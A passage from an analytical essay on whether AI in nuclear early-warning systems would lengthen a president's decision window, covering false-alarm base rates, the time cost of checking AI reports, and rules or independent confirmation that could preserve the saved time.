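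Everyone in the experiment had explicit casualty figures, so more accurate numbers would not have solved the problem. The result suggests that an AI could influence a president through the options it displayed, even if it recommended none of them. Participants were not responsible for a real decision and were not under missile attack, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a president would do. But they do suggest that a leader with two extra minutes and a correct report could still decide badly.

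### Checking the machine's answer

Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI would give leaders any extra time. Tests can measure how often a system is right on average, but cannot guarantee that it is right about a particular alarm. Even a very rare false alarm could start a nuclear war, so people would have to check each report of an attack. They would also have to allow for strange errors that a human observer would not make, and might need to know why the system had reached its conclusion, which modern AI often cannot explain clearly. These checks could take at least as much time as the AI had saved.

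A simple calculation supports their first step. Suppose the system never misses a real attack. If real attacks happen *r* times a year on average and the system falsely reports one *f* times a year, then:

chance that an alarm is real = *r* / (*r* + *f*)

If, hypothetically, a real attack came on average once in 1,000 years and a warning system gave one false alarm a century, an alarm would have only a 9 per cent chance of being real. Raising that to 90 per cent would require no more than one false alarm in 9,000 years, a rate no test programme could directly demonstrate. A real attack would be more likely in a crisis, which would make every alarm more believable, including the false ones.

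The effect on the decision window depends on how much new checking the AI requires:

time gained = time saved by the AI − extra time spent checking it

Crews already check warnings without AI, so only the checking that AI adds should count as a delay it causes. If a crew now takes two minutes to check a warning and would still have to do the same work after an instant AI report, the AI would save no time. If the crew also had to work out how the AI reached its answer, the president would have less time to decide than now.

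The best reply is that AI could do some of the checking. Agahi (2026) suggests in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect when a sensor is behaving strangely. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. A computer could easily have caught the June 1980 fault by comparing NORAD's outgoing messages with NORAD's own screens, though the remedy NORAD chose required no AI.

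Checking may also add less delay than Amoroso and colleagues suppose. In an ICBM attack, officers who want radar confirmation must wait about twelve minutes after assessing the satellite report. They could examine the AI's conclusion during that wait without delaying anyone. This would not help with checking the radar data or with an attack from a nearby submarine.

The reply is strongest for software that runs one specific test, such as comparing heat signatures, and leaves the original data available. It is much weaker for a second AI trained on the same data as the first, because both could make the same mistake. Falcone and colleagues also point out that an enemy might feed the system false data designed to pass any automatic check it knew about. So the argument that checking would use up the saved time is convincing for an AI that replaces the crew's judgement, but not for one that gives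 the crew a second opinion.

### How leaders could keep the time

Extra time is most useful to a leader who can let the decision window close without losing the ability to retaliate. That requires weapons and communications that can survive an attack. Without them, a leader given two more minutes would still have to decide before the window closed. Falcone and colleagues favour a delayed order of the kind Winnefeld proposed, partly because it would let a warning crew keep checking after its first report.

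A government could also set aside the saved time by rule. Suppose AI let officials reach the president two minutes earlier, and the command system accepted no launch order during those two minutes. The president would still have the ten minutes available today, plus two in which nobody could ask for an immediate answer. The rule would not make launching slower than it is now, but defenders of prompt launch could still argue that the two minutes would be better used to launch in time against a faster attack, as the absorption claim predicts planners would want to do.

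Amoroso and colleagues make the related proposal that designers slow down decisions where a mistake would be especially serious. The Air Force once accepted a deliberate delay when it lengthened the Minuteman crews' launch procedure. But if Blair's account is right, that delay was gone by the early 1970s, so a delay that exists only in a procedure may not last. A president could also waive the rule during an attack.

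Independent confirmation would make the extra time more useful. Satellite and radar data would need to reach the people assessing it by separate routes, at least one of which bypassed the AI, and crews would need practice reading the original data. Officials could still take precautions while they waited. The RSIS commentary suggests asking whether a response is visible to others, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments and whether it narrows later choices. Sending bomber crews to their aircraft is easy to reverse, though an enemy might notice.

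The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold regular, independent reviews of how AI could contribute to an accidental or unauthorised launch. Reviewers could time the same warning exercise with and without AI, and record when the president first heard of the attack, when a second sensor confirmed it and when advisers first asked for a decision. If the AI saved two minutes but the advisers also asked for a decision two minutes earlier, the president would have no extra time to decide.
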